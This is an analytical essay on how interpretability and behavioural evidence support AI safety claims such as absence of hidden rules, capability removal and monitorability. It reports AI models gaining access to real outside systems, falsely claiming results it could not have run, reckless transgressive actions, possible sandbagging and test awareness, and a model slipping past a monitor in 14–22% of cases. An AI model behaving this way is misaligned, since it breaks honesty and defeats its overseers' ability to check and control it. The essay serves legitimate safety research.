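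Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which earlier system cards (the reports published with each model) had described. So behavioral tests had found the tendencies, but hadn't shown what they would lead to on a live network. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases because it overlooked some of the runs that had internet access.

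### No harmful mechanism present

A good fit to a benign algorithm is poor evidence that a network contains nothing else. Suppose the refund model follows a sensible algorithm, except that it approves any request containing a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 requests. Each swap involves two requests, so about one swap in 5,000 involves the phrase, and the hidden rule can lower the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the algorithm matches 99% of swaps, the unexplained 1% is fifty times the rule's maximum effect. A random sample of 3,000 requests also has a 74% chance of not containing the phrase.

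Circuit faithfulness has the same weakness. If a circuit reproduces the model's ordinary decisions with everything outside it ablated, those decisions don't need the rest of the network. But the hidden rule may be in the rest, which the test ablates. The researcher has to examine what the algorithm and the circuit leave out to decide whether the safety claim holds.

Gross and colleagues' proofs account for what the explanation leaves out, but nobody has used them to get a useful guarantee for a large language model.

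In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. Nanda argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but can hardly prove that a model has no circuit for deception, because they may have missed it.

A search that finds nothing is more informative if researchers know how often it succeeds. They can plant hidden rules in copies of the model and count how many the search finds. Suppose they initially think there is a 10% chance of a hidden rule. If the search finds 90% of planted rules but nothing in the real model, the chance falls to 1.1%. If it finds only half of the planted rules, the chance falls to 5.3%. Both figures assume that real rules are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic.

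When the tests conflict, credible evidence of a problem from one test should usually override negative results from the others. If a phrase causes the model to approve a fraudulent request, an internal search that finds nothing has missed the cause. If the model behaves well but the internal evidence looks suspicious, confidence that the problem is absent should drop until someone explains the evidence, for example by showing that the same method gives the same result on a model known to be harmless.

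### A capability has been removed

"Removed" can refer to what a service does or to what a model's weights can do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards. On most interfaces, when Fable's classifiers flag a request about cyberattacks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers consistently flagged requests in the cyber tests, so Fable scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced full working exploits in 222 of 410 runs on a benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

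Someone who tested only Fable could correctly conclude that the service doesn't offer the stronger capability, but would be wrong to conclude that the weights lack it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights or finds a way around the classifiers.

If the claim is that a capability is gone from the weights, the strongest test is a serious attempt to get it back with better prompts, worked examples or a little more training. Researchers can also check whether the model relearns the capability faster than a similar model that never had it, which would suggest that much of it was still there. An ablation that lowers accuracy is weaker evidence, because deleting a single direction often leaves other copies of the same information.

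A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked 500 transcripts of a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards taking tests on biological and chemical weapons, and 300 transcripts from cyber tests. A grader model rated no transcript above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. But the grader had only the transcripts, so it could easily miss a model that failed on purpose without writing anything suspicious.

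One successful recovery of the knowledge refutes the claim that it was removed, whatever an ablation showed. Failed attempts support the claim only in proportion to the effort put into them. If a probe can still read the knowledge, the staff should keep trying to recover it, but the probe result doesn't by itself refute the claim, because the model may be unable to use information that a probe can read.

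### An internal variable can be monitored

The relevant measures of a monitor are how often it misses harmful cases and how often it raises false alarms. It doesn't have to detect the cause of a behavior, just as a smoke alarm works although smoke doesn't cause fires.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic runs a probe on the model's activations to screen all traffic. The probe sends anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. This second model can correct the probe's false alarms, but it doesn't receive traffic the probe doesn't flag. The probe therefore needs a very low miss rate but can tolerate many false alarms.

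Interchange tests matter more when the safety claim is about how long a monitor will keep working, because counterfactual simulation held up better than an ordinary probe when the price task changed currency. But a high IIA doesn't guarantee a good monitor, as Campos and colleagues found with one of their two code-writing models.

If a probe works well but swapping its variable changes nothing, the staff can keep using it on familiar traffic and should retest it whenever the traffic or the model changes. If the swap works but the probe misses many harmful cases, they shouldn't use the probe as a monitor.

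The test should also include a model that tries to get past the monitor. On LinuxArena, one of the tests Anthropic uses for this, Mythos 5.1 completed its hidden task undetected in 22% of cases without extended thinking (written reasoning before the answer) and in 13.9% with it. That monitor reads transcripts, but an internal monitor, which reads activations, needs the same kind of trial. Mythos 5.1 is also among the models Anthropic has found best at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the reasoning may leave out what matters. This makes internal monitors more attractive.

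### Safety cases and system cards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases for advanced AI a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have since drafted examples, including an argument that a model can't do serious cyber harm and one that relies on controls around the model. The paper argues that work on alignment safety cases gives too little attention to hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies especially to interpretability evidence, because a circuit or alignment map describes one version of a network, and further training can change the network.

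Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety case can look complete even when the people relying on it don't understand the system. They propose that its writers list every simplification they use and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. A high-level algorithm is one such simplification. An algorithm that matches the refund model on 95% of swaps may be true enough to help engineers track down a bug, but not to rule out a hidden rule.

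Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. It uses eight claims to argue about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend. One claim is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Four arguments support it:

1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests it is unlikely.
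2. Experience with adversarially designed training suggests it is somewhat unlikely.
3. The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
4. The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Internal evidence contributes to the argument through the alignment assessment. Four arguments of this strength can support "very unlikely" only if they could fail separately. But a model that could hide its aims would undermine both the experience with earlier models and the assessment. The argument therefore depends heavily on the report's opening claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

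In the September system card, Anthropic reported getting internal evidence about Mythos 5.1 from a natural language autoencoder, a model that describes activations in words. A Claude-based investigator looked for differences between these descriptions and what Mythos 5.1 had written.

In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that version 2 "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. The descriptions at that point referred to inventing an experiment. In another, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it, and kept steering the user toward friends and a therapist. Several descriptions presented the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned a test.

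Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment. That conclusion adds little support to a claim that a mechanism is absent, because behavioral monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning. An internal check that starts from flagged behavior can explain that behavior, but it probably won't find a mechanism that has never affected the behavior. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model.

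Where internal and behavioral evidence differed, behavior has mostly decided the outcome. Anthropic reported the mismatch in the conversation about emotional support without changing its verdict. In August it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but the reason was the cybersecurity incidents. Internal evidence has had more influence on how the company interprets bad behavior. In June, Anthropic reported that its earlier model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless actions. It also reported interpretability analyses indicating that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which would mean they weren't innocent mistakes.

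*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from the model's behavioral audit, internal readings linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction.

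If 43% of the 3,000 clean trials in the refund example didn't count, 1,710 would remain, and the bound would rise only from 0.10% to roughly 0.18%. But the remaining trials wouldn't be a random sample. The scenarios that look most like tests are probably the ones that offered the model an obvious chance to do harm, so excluding them could remove most of the useful evidence.

Researchers could suppress the model's awareness of being tested and rerun the same scenarios. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites work of this kind by Anthropic on a Claude Sonnet model. Simple steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction, worked better there than complex methods. Steering might change behavior only by disturbing the model, so the experiment would still need a control, such as steering along random directions.

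Outside evaluators have often had less to work with than the developer. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Reviewers with this level of access can find gaps in the argument, but they can't check the readings of the model's internals that support it. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators.

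It is also unclear what finding would change a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low and thinks most such decisions are good, but considers them ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz also complains that the system card doesn't say what biological risk score would have crossed the threshold. The same question applies to the internal evidence for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic rated how much each pattern revealed about the model's motives on a five-point scale, but didn't say what rating would raise the risk level.

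### How much weight internal evidence can bear

Developers have reason to want more from interpretability than it now provides. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described finding out how models work as overridingly important. He also thinks recent research has made progress on a problem long considered impossible to solve.

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach, in which researchers pick a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal, start with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes probes as boring tools that work and calls for a portfolio of methods. On this view, internal evidence is one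 of several layers of defense and is most useful when it catches errors that behavioral tests miss.

Nanda also thinks that people who demand interpretability because behavioral tests are flawed often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. The conflicts between the tests support this, because an internal test can pass on an untrained network or miss a variable that the network uses.

Other critics doubt that a full explanation of a model is possible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no description short enough for people to grasp. The evidence from addition is somewhat discouraging on this point, since researchers still disagree about how models add two-digit numbers.

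One defense of full understanding, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on it objects that no human can hold all of a model's details in mind, and expects that defenders might then settle for a weaker goal, that a person with plenty of time could answer any specific question about the model. Another defense, in a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's theories would be good for, so demanding a clear path to usefulness may rule out the most important work.

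*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that when researchers judge methods by their scores, they understand less about the model. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, the same tool Anthropic used. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, mentions the same risk, but reports that the company treats repeated mentions of a concept across a transcript as solid evidence. Repetition helps rule out random errors but not ones the tool makes consistently.

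The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. A researcher can measure directly whether a probe catches fraud, and a full account of the model would add little. The pragmatic approach works less well for showing that a model has no unknown mechanisms, because nobody can design a task around a mechanism they haven't thought of. A complete explanation would settle that question, but no method comes close to one for a large model, so internal evidence can currently justify alarm much better than reassurance.

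### An order of work and the cost of errors

For a given claim, the staff could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the claim, the inputs it covers, and the cost of each kind of mistake before seeing any results.
2. Test a random sample from the known range and calculate the bound on the failure rate. If the claim covers only that range, stop here.
3. Choose shifted inputs in advance and measure accuracy on them. Where the model fails, narrow the claim.
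4. If the claim goes further still, fit an algorithm with a simple alignment map and score it on the shifted inputs, including those the model gets wrong. Run the same search on an untrained copy and with an absurd algorithm, to see how easily it passes by mistake.
5. Ablate the part that the search found, and swap the whole region around it.
6. If two results conflict, repeat one test while changing only its inputs, its replacement values or its measure, until the cause is clear.
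7. For claims that something is absent or gone, spend most of the effort on triggering or recovering it, and report how often the same methods succeed on planted cases.
8. Update the confidence in the claim, and accept it only if the confidence $p$ is high enough for the costs:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{accept}}}{C_{\text{accept}} + C_{\text{reject}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{accept}}$ is how bad it is to accept the claim if it is false, and $C_{\text{reject}}$ is how bad it is to reject it if it is true. If the two errors are equally bad, the 60% from the lenient test is enough. If wrongly accepting the claim is 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the staff need just over 95%, so even the 90% from the strict test is not enough.

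| Claim | Cost of accepting it when false | Cost of rejecting it when true |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on a known range | More errors than expected, usually visible and fixable | People keep doing work the model could do |
| Reliable beyond it | Errors concentrated on new inputs, where few people are checking | New testing for every new use |
| No harmful mechanism | Harm that may be hidden or irreversible | Delay, or costly oversight of a safe model |
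| Capability removed | Someone recovers the capability and misuses it | Restrictions on a harmless model |
| Variable can be monitored | Harm passes while staff relax other checks | Loss of a cheap layer of defense |

Skipping the internal tests in steps 4 and 5 saves time and adds almost no risk when the safety claim covers only the known range. For other claims, it can mean deploying a model whose good scores depend on a shortcut. A researcher who gives internal tests too much weight may reject a reliable model because it doesn't match one proposed algorithm.

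The staff may not be able to reach the confidence they need that a model has no hidden mechanism. If missing one is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they need more than 99% confidence, and even the search that found 90% of planted rules left them at 98.9%. They can then switch to a claim that is easier to test, that their oversight would catch the harm even if the mechanism exists. This claim can fall short too, since the model got past the monitor in 14–22% of cases in Anthropic's LinuxArena result.
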